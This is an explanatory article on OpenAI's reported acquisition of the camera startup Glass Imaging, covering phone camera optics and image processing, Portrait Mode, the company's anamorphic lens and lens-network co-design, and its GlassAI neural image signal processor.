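# OpenAI's purchase of the camera startup Glass Imaging

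## What OpenAI bought, and how a phone camera makes a picture

Glass Imaging is a startup in Los Altos, California, that makes image-processing software for phones and other small cameras. On 14 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had bought the company in a deal valuing it at more than $300 million. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had announced a purchase when Constantin (2026) relayed the story the next day in *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m*. Ziv Attar and Tom Bishop, who both came from Apple, founded the startup in 2019. At Apple they had worked on the software behind Portrait Mode, the iPhone setting that blurs the background of a picture, according to Riley's *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M* (2026).

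The startup's product, GlassAI, is a neural network that turns the unprocessed readings of one particular camera model into a finished picture. Phones have long done this conversion in a series of separate steps that engineers design by hand. The case for replacing those steps depends on what happens to the light before and during them.

### From light to file

Light leaves each point of a scene in many directions. A lens collects a cone of this light and bends the rays back together, ideally at one point on the image sensor. No single piece of glass or plastic does this well. A modern phone camera has around a dozen such pieces, called lens elements, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (Chugunov, 2025). Together they correct most of the errors that any one of them would produce alone.

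The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, normally one per pixel, which convert photons into electric charge. A circuit measures the charge and turns it into a number. Since a photodiode responds to light of any colour, manufacturers cover the grid with a colour filter array, a pattern of red, green and blue filters, so that each pixel records only one colour. The usual pattern, which dates from Bryce Bayer's work at Kodak in 1975, puts two green filters, one red and one blue over every square of four pixels. Many of the 200-megapixel sensors in current phones use a coarser version, in which each colour covers a block of four by four pixels, so a row can have four consecutive pixels with no green reading.

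The resulting table of numbers is the RAW image. Without further processing, it looks dark, greenish and chequered. *Project Indigo* (Levoy and Kainz, 2025), which describes an experimental camera app from Adobe, lists white balance, colour correction and demosaicing as the minimum processing needed to produce a recognisable picture.

An image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated circuit, does that and much more within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional sequence of steps. The ISP first corrects the RAW data by subtracting the small value that a pixel records even in complete darkness, filling in defective pixels from their neighbours, and brightening the corners, where less light arrives.

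The phone then estimates the two colours that each pixel did not record, which make up two-thirds of the colour values in the finished photograph. This step is called demosaicing. At a red pixel, the simplest method averages the nearest green readings to estimate green and the nearest blue readings to estimate blue. Better methods give more weight to neighbours that resemble the pixel, to avoid averaging across the edge of an object.

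For white balance, the ISP estimates the tint of the light in the scene and divides it out, so that white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp. A three-by-three matrix specific to the sensor converts the camera's own red, green and blue values into standard ones. Tone mapping compresses the 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels of the RAW data into the 256 to 1,024 that a picture file usually holds. Most phones also brighten and darken different regions by different amounts, so that a face indoors and a sunlit cliff outside the window are both visible.

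Modern noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of similar-looking pixels. This removes grain and, if the maker overdoes it, fine texture. Sharpening increases contrast at edges, and the ISP compresses the result, typically as a JPEG.

The order of the steps varies. In *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, a Samsung paper, Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025) put noise reduction before colour processing, while Delbracio and colleagues place it after tone mapping and add that some chips do it at both points. Engineers can inspect and tune each step separately, though Afifi and colleagues concede that the tuning takes a lot of work. However, errors in one step carry into the next. Li and Li (2026), who want cleaner input for object-detection software, list several such errors in *FreqAdapt*. For example, demosaicing can blur fine patterns and produce false colours, and aggressive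 sharpening amplifies noise and creates halos around edges.

Chugunov thinks it very likely that most digital photographs now come from a burst, several frames that a phone takes in quick succession and merges into one picture. In ordinary light, the phone records frames continuously while the camera app is open. When the user presses the button, the software picks a frame from about that moment as its reference, aligns the others to it and combines them. Averaging *n* frames divides random noise by the square root of *n*, so averaging nine frames reduces the noise to a third. The app that Levoy and Kainz describe merges up to 32 frames.

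The square-root rule holds only if nothing moves between frames, which is rarely the case with a hand-held phone. Google's HDR+, one of the first burst systems in mass use, therefore merges its two to eight RAW frames tile by tile, before demosaicing. If a tile differs from the reference frame by much more than noise would explain, the software gives that tile less weight, down to using the reference alone.

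### What the sensor records

Everything up to the RAW image fits in one line:

RAW = mosaic(scene blurred by the PSF) + noise

The point spread function (PSF) is the blurred spot that a camera makes from a single point of light. A scene consists of many points, and the light on the sensor is the sum of their overlapping spots. The colour filter array, or mosaic, then discards two of the three colours at each pixel, and the recorded values also contain noise. The shape of the PSF differs between the centre of the frame and the corners, and between red and blue light. On sensors where four pixels share one microlens, it differs even among those four.

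Demosaicing deals with the mosaic, and noise reduction and burst merging deal with the noise, but no step in the traditional ISP deals with the PSF. Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) build their argument in *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* on this gap. The paper comes from Glass Imaging, which has a commercial interest in that argument, but on this point it describes common practice. The sequence in Delbracio and colleagues has no such step either.

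Taking a burst of frames doesn't remove lens blur either, because every frame has the same blur and averaging them preserves it. Small hand movements between frames let software recover detail that fell between the pixels, as Adobe's app does at high zoom, but not detail that the lens blurred.

### Why small cameras suffer most

Photons arrive at random moments, so the count at a pixel that collects *N* on average varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. The relative noise is therefore 1/√*N*, or 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. The sensor's electronics add more noise. A phone collects few photons. Delbracio and colleagues put the typical phone sensor of 2021 at about 5 × 4 mm, compared with 36 × 24 mm in a full-frame camera, and estimated that the small aperture reduces the light a phone collects by two orders of magnitude.

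How much of that light one pixel gets depends on the pixel pitch and the F-number. Pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels, measured in micrometres (µm). The F-number is the focal length divided by the diameter of the aperture, so a smaller F-number means a wider aperture. The light per pixel is proportional to (pitch ÷ F-number)².

The telephoto camera of the iPhone 7 Plus, from 2016, had a pixel pitch of 1.0 µm and an aperture of F/2.8. The telephoto camera of the recent Honor Magic8 Pro has a pitch of 0.56 µm and an aperture of F/2.6. If exposure time and sensor efficiency are equal, each pixel in the Honor receives about 36% as much light as a pixel in the iPhone. Smaller pixels don't reduce the total light a sensor collects, because they only divide it among more pixels, but they make each pixel's reading noisier.

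Phones are also short of space. A phone's thickness limits the distance between lens and sensor, which limits the focal length. Makers of telephoto cameras get around this with folded optics, which turn the light sideways so it travels along the body of the phone. These modules still take up room that the battery and other parts need, and lens designers have very little room to add another element to correct an error.

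### Opposing pressures on the aperture

Even a perfect lens does not image a point as a point. Light is a wave, and it spreads whenever it passes through an opening, an effect known as diffraction. The result is a small bright disc with faint rings around it, the Airy disc, and no lens can focus a beam to anything smaller, as Hollows and James explain in *The Airy Disk and Diffraction Limit*. Edmund Optics' *The Diffraction Limit and f/#* gives its size:

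diameter of the spot ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × F-number

For green light (wavelength 0.55 µm) at F/2.6, this comes to 2.44 × 0.55 × 2.6, or about 3.5 µm. The pixel pitch is 0.56 µm, so the spot is about six pixels wide. That slightly overstates the blur, because the formula measures the disc out to its first dark ring. About 84% of the light falls inside the ring, according to SPIE, the international optics society, and most of that falls near the middle. At half its peak brightness, the spot is about 2.6 pixels wide. Even in this best case, one point of light in the scene spreads over many pixels.

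A wider aperture shrinks the disc and admits more light, so designers have moved to wider apertures. The Oppo Find X9 Pro, with 0.5 µm pixels, has an F/2.1 telephoto lens. But a wider aperture also increases aberration, the blur or colour fringing that arises when a lens does not bring all rays to one point. It lets in rays through the outer rim of the lens, which are the hardest to focus.

Spherical aberration occurs when rays through the rim of a lens focus at a different distance from rays through its center. In the textbook approximation, the resulting blur grows with the cube of the aperture's diameter. Opening a given lens from F/2.6 to F/2.1 would shrink the diffraction spot by about a fifth but nearly double this blur. Other aberrations grow more slowly. A designer can reshape the lens to limit them all, but every correction makes the lens more expensive or thicker. Narrowing the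 aperture again would enlarge the diffraction spot and let in less light. Li and colleagues call the point where smaller pixels stop helping the "telephoto physics wall".

### How much detail survives

Engineers measure detail in cycles per millimetre on the sensor, where a cycle is one dark stripe and one light one. Recording a cycle takes at least two pixels, so the sampling limit is 1/(2 × pixel pitch), or about 890 cycles/mm at a pitch of 0.56 µm. Finer stripes appear in the picture as coarse false stripes, called moiré. The practical limit for any one colour is lower because pixels with the same filter are further apart.

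The lens also limits detail, because diffraction removes all contrast from patterns finer than 1/(wavelength × F-number), about 700 cycles/mm at F/2.6 in green light. The table compares the two limits for four telephoto cameras. The pitches and F-numbers come from Li and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formulas, assuming green light and a flawless lens.

| Phone | Pitch (µm) | F-number | Diffraction spot (µm) | Spot in pixels | Sampling limit (cycles/mm) | Diffraction limit (cycles/mm) |
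|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 Plus | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 500 | 650 |
| Pixel 6 Pro | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 625 | 520 |
| Honor Magic8 Pro | 0.56 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 890 | 700 |
| Oppo Find X9 Pro | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 1,000 | 870 |

Pixel size limited resolution more than the lens did in the iPhone 7 Plus, but in the three later phones the lens limits it more, even without counting aberrations.

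Contrast drops substantially before the lens reaches its limit, where no contrast is left, so engineers prefer to use MTF50, the fineness of detail, in cycles per millimetre, at which a camera keeps half the original contrast. MTF stands for modulation transfer function, the curve of remaining contrast against fineness. A perfect F/2.6 lens in green light drops to half contrast at about 280 cycles/mm and to zero at 700. A real lens has aberrations, so it drops to half contrast at fewer cycles/mm.

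Sharpening is an imperfect remedy because it adds halos around edges. The common method, the unsharp mask, makes a blurred copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original and adds the difference back to the original. If the brightness across a soft edge runs 100, 100, 125, 175, 200, 200, and the blurred copy averages each pixel with its two neighbours, adding back the full difference gives 100, 92, 117, 183, 208, 200. The edge looks crisper because its steepest step has grown from 50 to 67, but it also has a dark rim and a bright rim that were not in the scene. These rims form the halo familiar from over-sharpened phone pictures.

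If the lens has smeared fine stripes into an even grey, the blurred copy is the same grey, so the difference is zero and the mask adds nothing. Where a little contrast remains, the mask can raise it, but it raises noise at the same scale by the same factor. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a traditional ISP with a light unsharp mask at the end resolved hardly more detail than plain demosaicing. A heavier mask would presumably have scored somewhat higher, but with worse halos and more noise.

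Undoing blur properly means working backwards from the PSF, a calculation called deconvolution. If the lens leaves a tenth of the contrast at some level of detail, the software multiplies the signal there by ten. This multiplies the noise by ten too, so deblurring works against noise reduction. The software also needs to know that lens's PSF in every part of the frame. Li and colleagues say traditional ISPs lack deconvolution because earlier phones had limited computing power. In 2021, Delbracio and colleagues still considered the best neural methods for aligning the frames of a burst too demanding for many phones.

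Phone chips now commonly include a neural processing unit (NPU), a part built to run neural networks efficiently. It mostly does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, using little energy. Glass Imaging designed its network to run on an NPU.

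## Before 2023: Portrait Mode and a new kind of phone lens

Before Ziv Attar founded Glass Imaging with Tom Bishop, he co-founded LinX Imaging, in the Israeli town of Zikhron Yaakov, to address the size limits of phone cameras. LinX put several small lenses side by side where a phone normally had one larger lens. Attar had been a senior optics specialist at the defence company Rafael, and his LinX co-founder, Andrey Tovchigrechko, had developed algorithms at Samsung, according to domain-b's *Apple acquires Israeli DSLR-quality camera technology company LinX* (2015). LinX was founded in 2011 according to that article, but in 2009 according to Globes' *Apple acquires Israeli co LinX Imaging for $20m* (2015).

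### Several small lenses instead of one

Dividing the light among several lenses makes a camera thinner because each lens serves a smaller sensor and can have a shorter focal length. For a given angle of view, focal length is proportional to sensor width, and it accounts for much of a module's height. Two sensors with half the area each are 1/√2 as wide as the original, so their lenses can sit 1.4 times closer. Four sensors with a quarter of the area each halve the height. LinX's own figures, which the blog Image Sensors World (2014) reproduced, show a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which fits this calculation. The company offered arrays of two, three and four cameras, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Israeli Camera Tech Company LinX Imaging for ~$20 Million* (2015).

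LinX could also leave the colour filters off one of the sensors. Colour filters absorb most of the light that reaches them, and the company said a sensor without them was three times as sensitive. But using several lenses meant the software had to line up pictures taken from slightly different positions. Near the edge of an object, one lens captures background that the object hides from another, so that part of the picture has no match in the other. LinX said its engineers had solved these problems.

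The different positions were also useful because software can calculate distances from them. In its 2014 announcement, LinX Imaging listed automatic background removal, refocusing, augmented reality and face recognition among the applications.

LinX ran a pilot project with Samsung and held advanced talks about selling itself to Samsung or LG, according to Globes, but Samsung never put the cameras in a phone. Apple bought LinX in April 2015 and confirmed the purchase without saying what it was for. Unnamed sources put the price at about $20 million.

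Attar moved to Apple with the deal. Bishop, a specialist in image-processing algorithms, worked there from 2013 to 2018, according to the biographies in CXOTalk's *Ex-Apple Engineers*, an interview with both men. The biographies credit Attar with leading several projects, including Portrait Mode, and Bishop with developing core technology for it. Portrait Mode arrived with the iPhone 7 Plus in 2016, a year after the LinX purchase. Like LinX's products, it used two cameras and a map of distances, but this similarity alone doesn't prove that Apple reused LinX's designs.

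### How Portrait Mode works

A large camera's lens has a wide opening, so light from a point behind the subject reaches the sensor as a broad disc, which blurs the background of a portrait. A phone's lens has an opening of about two millimetres, so its discs are too small to notice. Portrait Mode calculates the blur that a larger lens would have made, which requires the distance to everything in the scene.

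Portrait Mode on the iPhone 7 Plus starts with two pictures, taken at the same moment by rear cameras that sit side by side. One camera is wide-angle and the other is telephoto, so the software first has to scale the pictures to the same size and correct for any difference in the direction the lenses point.

The software then measures disparity, the sideways shift of an object between the two views. A finger held close to the face appears to move a lot when a person closes one eye and then the other, while a distant tree hardly moves. The software takes a small patch around a pixel in one picture and slides it along the same row of the other to find the best match.

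The disparity gives the depth. Suppose that a point lies at distance *Z* in front of the phone and a distance *X* to the right of the first camera. A lens with focal length *f* puts its image at *f* × *X* / *Z* from the centre of the sensor. The second camera sits a distance *B*, the baseline, further to the right, so there the image lies at *f* × (*X* − *B*) / *Z*. Subtracting one from the other removes *X* and leaves a disparity of *f* × *B* / *Z*, or, turned round:

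depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

A phone might have, in round numbers, two cameras 10 mm apart, each with a focal length of 4 mm and pixels 1 µm wide. If a face shifts by 20 pixels, or 0.02 mm, between the two images, it is 4 × 10 / 0.02 = 2,000 mm, or 2 m, away. A wall behind it that shifts by 10 pixels is 4 m away. Repeating this calculation for every pixel produces a depth map, a picture in which each value is a distance.

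The last step is the synthetic blur. The software leaves the subject sharp and spreads every other pixel over a disc, whose size depends on how far the pixel lies in front of or behind the subject. For a real lens focused on the face, the width of the disc is very nearly:

blur = (lens opening / baseline) × difference in disparity from the face

The software can therefore imitate a lens with a 10 mm opening, as wide as the baseline in this example, by using the difference in disparity directly as the blur width. Each point on the wall becomes a disc 10 pixels wide. The phone's own F/1.8 lens has a 2.2 mm opening and would blur the wall by only about 2 pixels.

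| Distance | Disparity (pixels) | Calculated distance if the disparity comes out one pixel too small | Blur for a 10 mm opening (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 40 | 1.03 m | 20 |
| 2 m (face) | 20 | 2.11 m | 0 |
| 4 m | 10 | 4.44 m | 10 |
| 10 m | 4 | 13.3 m | 16 |
| 40 m | 1 | infinite | 19 |

The third column shows how quickly the method loses accuracy with distance. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to the face by 11 cm, but changes it by more than 3 m for an object 10 m away. This matters less for Portrait Mode than it seems, because the same error changes the blur by only one pixel at any distance. Attar told CXOTalk that the depth map was not perfectly accurate but was good enough to mimic the blur of a big camera.

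### Why hair goes wrong

Hair is much harder because a strand 0.1 mm thick at a distance of 2 m makes an image 0.2 µm wide, a fifth of a pixel in the example above. The pixel records a mixture of hair and wall, but the depth map stores only one distance per pixel. The software must assign the pixel either to the hair, which leaves a sharp speck of wall in the picture, or to the wall, which blurs the strand into the background.

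Matching also fails there. A patch big enough to be recognisable contains several strands of hair and the background between them. These shift by different amounts, so no position in the other picture fits the whole patch. Only one camera captures the strip of wall beside the head, so the software has to guess the strip's depth. In the example, the strip is 10 pixels wide, which is the difference between the two disparities.

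Even a perfect depth map would not let a phone fully reproduce a large camera's blur around hair. A wide lens collects background light that passes on both sides of a thin strand, so it captures some of what lies behind the hair. A phone with two small openings records little of that light, and software has to make up the rest. Bishop told Computer Vision News (2022) that Portrait Mode still produced errors around hair against a complicated background. He wanted to produce the blur optically instead, which would also work for video.

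### A larger sensor in a thin phone

Glass Imaging, founded in 2019, began as a hardware company. Its earliest documented idea is in a patent first filed on 14 December 2019, *Forming Combined Image by Imaging System with Rotatable Reflector* (Attar, 2021). Attar argued that phones had run out of ways to collect light. Their apertures had stopped widening at around F/1.8. Without stabilisation, a wide-angle phone camera could expose for about 50 milliseconds before the user's hands blurred the picture. Moving the lens to compensate for the shake extended this to 200 or 300 milliseconds, but didn't prevent blur from people moving in the shot. The sensor couldn't grow either, because the lens and the housing would have to grow with it.

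Attar's solution was to stand the sensor on edge inside the phone, with a mirror behind the window to turn the light towards it. The phone's thickness then limits only one side of the sensor, and the other can extend across the phone. A long, narrow sensor would normally take a long, narrow picture, so a motor rotates the mirror and the camera photographs the scene in adjacent strips, which software joins. The obvious risk is that something moves between strips.

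By March 2022 the company was promoting a design that needed no scanning. It used an anamorphic lens, which magnifies a picture by different amounts horizontally and vertically. Film studios widely adopted such lenses in the 1950s to squeeze a wide view onto standard 35 mm film, and a second lens in the projector stretched it again. Glass Imaging's lens squeezed the view onto a 24 × 8 mm sensor, according to PetaPixel's *Startup Uses Anamorphic Lenses to Improve Smartphone Image Quality* (2022), and software stretched the result to the proportions of 24 × 16 mm. A drawing in Computer Vision News shows a folded module with a mirror, the anamorphic lens elements and the sensor in a row, so the sensor's 8 mm side presumably ran along the phone's thickness.

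The company claimed 11 times the imaging area of the iPhone 13, whose sensor measures about 7 × 5 mm. That figure is based on the stretched picture, which is 24 × 16 mm, or 384 mm², against 35 mm² for the iPhone. Stretching a picture adds no light or pixels, and the sensor itself is 192 mm², five to six times the iPhone's area, according to MobileSyrup's *Startup pushes smartphone photography to DSLR levels with tiny cinema lenses*.

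Attar claimed that Glass's camera captured about nine times as much light as traditional designs, and Bishop claimed ten times. At the same F-number, light grows with the area of the sensor, so the sensor alone would collect 5.5 times as much light as the iPhone's. Reaching nine or ten times is possible, but it would also take a lens with an F-number about 1.3 times smaller. Nine times the light would cut the relative noise to a third.

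The company acknowledged that the design had drawbacks. The lens could not zoom optically, although Attar expected a crop from the large sensor to beat the zoom lenses of most phones. Focusing was harder because an anamorphic lens has a different focal length in each direction, and both directions have to come into focus together. The lens also produced many more distortions and aberrations than a round one. Attar said the designers had restricted these errors from the start to kinds that software could correct.

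### The seed round and the missing phone

LDV Capital, a venture firm that specialises in imaging, led a $2.2 million seed round. Optics and Photonics News' *Glass Imaging Secures US$20 Million* dates the first seed investment to 2021. The investors closed the deal after meeting the founders only by video and without seeing the hardware in person, according to LDV Capital's *Glass Imaging To Enable Smartphone Cameras To Replace Professional DSLR Cameras*. That autumn, one of them visited the office and saw a module the size of his little finger, wired to an iPad, photographing a car's licence plate a block and a half away. He judged the picture better than the one from a large Nikon on a tripod.

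This report comes from someone who had invested in the company, and he gave no measurements. The published comparisons with iPhones came from Glass Imaging itself, so MobileSyrup recommended some caution.

LDV Capital had mainly doubted whether the design would fit phone makers' supply chains and yearly schedules. By 2022 Glass Imaging had a phone-shaped third-generation prototype, but Attar expected a product to take another year and a half to two years after a contract, according to Inverse's *Glass' clever camera lens could bring DSLR-quality photos to your phone*. In August 2022 Bishop still hoped to reach the market within a couple of years, starting with expensive phones. Glass Imaging then had a core team of about six and planned to license its designs, Computer Vision News reported. A manufacturer would have had to change its lens, sensor, autofocus and the layout of the phone around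 them, while relying on a very small supplier.

No phone with the lens appears to have gone on sale. The company didn't abandon it. *Ziv Attar*, Trea's list of his patents, includes an application on mounting an anamorphic lens, published in May 2024, and others on a movable non-symmetric lens and a tiltable sensor, published in February 2025. In June 2025 the company was still offering phone makers optics and software together, now with a sensor twice the usual size and an aperture up to ten times larger, according to Optics and Photonics News. Its technology reached buyers in 2026 in the Honor 600, but that phone used only the company's software, on Honor's own camera, according to PetaPixel's *Years in the Making, Glass Imaging Is Delivering on its Promise* (2026). In *Computational Imaging*, slides from the same year, Aggarwal, one of the company's engineers, still calls the anamorphic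 lens a prototype.

### Designing the lens and the network together

The method behind the lens outlasted the lens itself. Lens designers traditionally make the sharpest lens they can within the limits of size and cost, and software engineers then deal with the remaining blur. Attar questioned that order in his conversation with CXOTalk, arguing that if a network can correct a flaw, there is no need to pay for a lens without it. A designer can accept the flaw in exchange for a benefit such as a thinner module, fewer lens elements or a larger sensor.

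This makes sense only for flaws that software can undo, which are not always the ones that look mildest. For example, one lens might keep 60% of the contrast in coarse stripes and none in fine ones, while another keeps 20% in both. The first lens looks sharper and would score better on MTF50. But the network can restore the second lens's picture by multiplying the contrast by five, which also multiplies the noise by five. It can't restore the fine stripes in the first lens's picture, because the lens kept none of their contrast. Which lens is better depends on the amount of noise, and therefore on the sensor and the light.

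Co-design leaves that trade-off to an optimisation program. It simulates the whole camera as one chain. A sharp picture stands in for the scene, and the program adds the lens's blur, the colour mosaic and the noise to produce RAW data. The network turns these back into a picture, and the program compares the result with the original:

error = average of (picture − scene)²

The error depends on the weights of the network and the measurements of the lens, such as the curvature of each surface and the gaps between surfaces. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how much a tiny change in any of these numbers would raise or lower the error. It works backwards from the finished picture through the network to the RAW data, then to the PSF, and then to the shape of the glass. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error and starts again with another picture. Ordinary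 neural network training works the same way, except that the lens stays fixed.

Simulating the lens takes the most computing time. To find the PSF, the program traces many rays from a point of light through each surface, bending them by the laws of refraction, and records where they land. It has to repeat this for different colours and parts of the frame, and again after every change to the lens. Glass Imaging therefore wrote its own ray-tracing tool for graphics processors. Aggarwal reports that it matches the results of Zemax, a standard commercial program, and runs about 100 times faster. At that speed, an optimisation that would have taken a week, with 10,000 rounds of one minute each, would take under two hours.

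The slides apply the method to an anamorphic telephoto lens with an extreme aperture of F/1. Compared with the F/2.6 telephoto lenses in current phones, it would put almost seven times as much light on each square millimetre of the sensor and shrink the diffraction spot from 3.5 to 1.3 µm. But opening a given lens from F/2.6 to F/1 would also increase the blur from spherical aberration about 18 times, because that blur grows with the cube of the aperture's diameter.

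An F/1 lens also has to be as wide as its focal length, which is a problem in a thin phone. The squeeze helps by letting the lens be narrower in one direction. With a squeeze of two, a lens might have a focal length of 16 mm along the phone's width but only 8 mm across its thickness, so an opening of 16 × 8 mm would be F/1 in both directions.

Aggarwal shows contrast curves before and after the joint optimisation and sample pictures in which the co-designed lens and network recover more detail than the network alone. The lens design comes from the company's simulation software, so the comparison does not cover the small differences between mass-produced lenses.

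Outside research supports the general approach, with limits. *Learned Off-aperture Encoding for Wide Field-of-view RGBD Imaging* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes optimising a network together with a diffractive element, a thin plate whose microscopic relief redirects light. The plate worked best between the aperture and the sensor. At the aperture, every part of it affects the whole picture, so it can't correct the corners separately from the centre. Right in front of the sensor, each part affects only a small area but can hardly redirect the light. In simulations with a simple lens and a field of view of about 45°, the in-between position improved the picture by more than 5 decibels over a plate at the aperture, reducing the average squared error to less than a third.

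That figure compares two co-designed cameras, so it doesn't measure how much co-design improves on designing the lens first and the software afterwards. But the team also went beyond simulation by building two working cameras and testing them indoors and outdoors.

Wei and colleagues report that co-designed cameras struggle with wide views because the computation is heavy and light arriving at a steep angle is hard to model. For their more complex camera, they optimised the three-element lens first, then kept it fixed while training the plate and the network. Phone lenses usually have more elements. Wei and colleagues also found commercial design software poorly suited to this kind of optimisation, which supports Glass Imaging's decision to write its own. A telephoto lens is probably easier to start with, since a five-times telephoto covers only about 20° from corner to corner, compared with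 roughly 80° for a phone's main camera.

A co-designed camera needs a manufacturer willing to build a new lens. The network can also work with a lens already in a phone if someone measures the lens's flaws and trains the network to correct them.

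## 2023 to 2025: one neural network in place of the processing chain

By November 2023, Glass Imaging was offering phone makers software for the cameras they already used, so a customer no longer had to rebuild a phone around an unusual lens. In PetaPixel's *New Neural Network Could Majorly Improve Smartphone Photography*, Attar described the product as a library of neural networks custom-trained for each camera on a phone. Phones had contained neural processors for some years, but used them only for jobs such as face detection or automatic white balance, which can work on a thumbnail of the picture. Attar said phone chips had only in the previous year or so become fast enough to process every pixel.

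To make GlassAI for a camera, the company measures the camera, trains a network with the measurements, and then adapts the network to the phone's chip.

### Measuring one camera

In the simplest form of the measurement, which Attar described to CXOTalk, an engineer photographs a printed chart of black squares on white and looks at the RAW data. The printed edges are sharp, so any softness comes from the camera. If the brightness across an edge runs 0, 10, 50, 90, 100, the steps between neighbouring pixels are 10, 40, 40 and 10, and these steps show the shape of the lens's blur in that direction. A greenish rim on one side of the edge and a magenta rim on the other mean that the lens puts different colours in slightly different places.

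Such a measurement applies only to one spot in the frame under one set of conditions. The blur differs between the centre and the corners, and it changes with the subject's distance, small autofocus errors, and the stabiliser's movement of the lens. The effect of noise depends on the amount and colour of the light. Attar guessed that one person would need a year to measure all this by hand for a single camera.

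Glass Imaging built a laboratory with robotics that does it in a few hours to two days and collects terabytes of data. One terabyte holds about 40,000 12-megapixel RAW frames at two bytes per pixel. Capturing that many in two days would mean taking a frame about every four seconds. The founders keep the exact procedure secret.

### From measurements to training pairs

The network learns from pairs, each consisting of a RAW image and the clean picture the network should produce from it. Machines produce these clean pictures. Li and colleagues call the training supervised because every RAW image has a clean picture to match. Bishop calls it self-supervised "in a way", because nobody has to label any pictures.

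Training requires clean pictures, which the camera never records. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated the camera to produce training data, using the PSFs they calculated for one lens across the frame. Simulation can produce any number of perfectly aligned pairs of blurred and clean images, but any error in the simulated lens carries over to the network.

Microsoft researchers wanted to correct pictures taken through a phone's screen. *Under display cameras with machine learning* describes how they used a real camera to photograph a picture on a monitor twice, once through a sample of the screen and once without it. This captures the real noise and blur, but a monitor can't reproduce the brightness of sunlight or scenes with depth.

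Glass Imaging hasn't disclosed its own method. Attar says the laboratory's measurements feed the training software, which could mean the company uses simulation, photographed pairs or both.

### Fitting the network into a phone

Li and colleagues describe a network with about 4.5 million weights in 45 to 50 layers. At two bytes each, the weights take up only 9 MB. Running the network is more demanding than storing it, requiring roughly 0.9 trillion multiplications and additions per megapixel.

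The designers keep that number down by simplifying the network after training. During training, some blocks have parallel branches whose results the network adds together, which makes good weights easier to find. The software merges these branches afterward, so the phone does fewer calculations and produces the same picture. For example, if one branch multiplies a pixel by 0.3 and another passes it on unchanged, a single multiplication by 1.3 can replace both.

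In 2023, Attar said GlassAI processed a 12-megapixel picture in about half a second on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, faster than Apple's own processing. The work grows with the number of pixels, so a 200-megapixel picture would take about eight seconds at the same speed. The largest sensors therefore need a faster chip, a smaller network or a crop. Attar also told CXOTalk that the NPU uses less power than traditional algorithms running for the same time on a phone's main or graphics processor.

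### A picture's route through GlassAI

When the user presses the button, the phone collects a burst of RAW frames. Software aligns the frames and passes them to the network, according to Aggarwal's slides. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the network also aligns the frames.

Along with the frames, the network receives a description of the noise and exposure at each pixel, so it can smooth a dim picture more than a bright one. It fills in the missing colours, removes noise and corrects the lens's blur in one pass. Each output pixel depends on an area 150 to 200 pixels across, much wider than the blur. Attar says this wide area helps the network remove coloured speckles. A traditional ISP removes them by averaging colours over neighbouring pixels, which also makes a thin red thread lose its colour. A network that takes in more of the thread can keep its colour.

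The result is a full-colour picture whose values are still proportional to the light in the scene. Further software combines different exposures, compresses the brightness range and adjusts the colours. Glass Imaging can supply these steps, but usually leaves them to the phone maker. Attar pointed out that ten brands with the same colour processing would all produce the same look, and that tastes differ between countries and change every few years.

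The user first sees a rough version of the picture and can keep shooting while the phone finishes it. Attar says the final file is smaller than usual because it contains less noise, which is hard to compress.

### What separate steps lose

Shivansh Rao, a machine-learning engineer at Glass Imaging, told PetaPixel that every step in a traditional ISP discards information that later steps can't recover. For example, if noise reduction averages the pixel values 90, 110, 90, 110 into 100, 100, 100, 100, fine stripes become identical to a blank wall, and later sharpening can't restore them.

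Demosaicing causes a less obvious loss. Suppose that every second pixel in a row records red, and that noise has raised one reading on an evenly lit wall:

100, –, 100, –, 120, –, 100

Filling the gaps with the average of the neighbours gives:

100, 100, 100, 110, 120, 110, 100

The error now covers three pixels and looks like a faint, soft line. A noise filter strong enough to remove it would also remove a real thread of that size. The RAW data often contain enough information to tell the two apart, because a pale thread would also have raised the green readings in between. A network that does both jobs at once can use those readings before anything has blended them.

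Lens blur complicates the choice further. If a lens reduces the contrast of some fine stripes to a tenth of its original level, they look much like noise, and a filter that doesn't account for the lens will smooth them away before a later step can sharpen them. Sharpening first would amplify the noise along with the stripes. A network trained on that lens and sensor can balance noise removal against sharpening.

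In principle, one large network can do at least as well as a chain of steps because it could learn to imitate the chain, but training doesn't guarantee that it will do better. GlassAI also differs from a traditional ISP because it uses measurements of the lens and does far more calculation per pixel. The company's comparisons with finished phones test all these differences together, so they don't show how much of any improvement comes from merging the steps.

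### Earlier learned ISPs

Researchers were combining processing steps long before GlassAI. *Deep Camera* (2019) traces joint methods for demosaicing and noise reduction back to 2006. The early methods relied on hand-designed mathematics. In 2016, Gharbi and colleagues trained a neural network to do both jobs. According to Li and colleagues, it clearly outperformed separate traditional steps.

In *DeepISP* (2018), Schwartz, Giryes and Bronstein added colour correction and image adjustment. They photographed scenes with a Samsung S7 in low and good light, and trained a network to turn the dark RAW images into attractive finished pictures. In their tests, people preferred the results to those of Samsung's ISP. *Deep Camera* put seven steps into one network, from repairing defective pixels to the final brightness curve. In 2020, Ignatov, Van Gool and Timofte presented PyNET, a single network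 meant to replace a phone's entire ISP. It learned to turn RAW images from a Huawei phone into pictures like those of a Canon DSLR.

Two cameras never photograph a scene from exactly the same position, so such pairs don't line up perfectly. By 2021, researchers had published ways to train on misaligned pairs and held a competition for learned ISPs that run on phone NPUs, according to the bibliography of the 2023 survey *ISP meets Deep Learning*.

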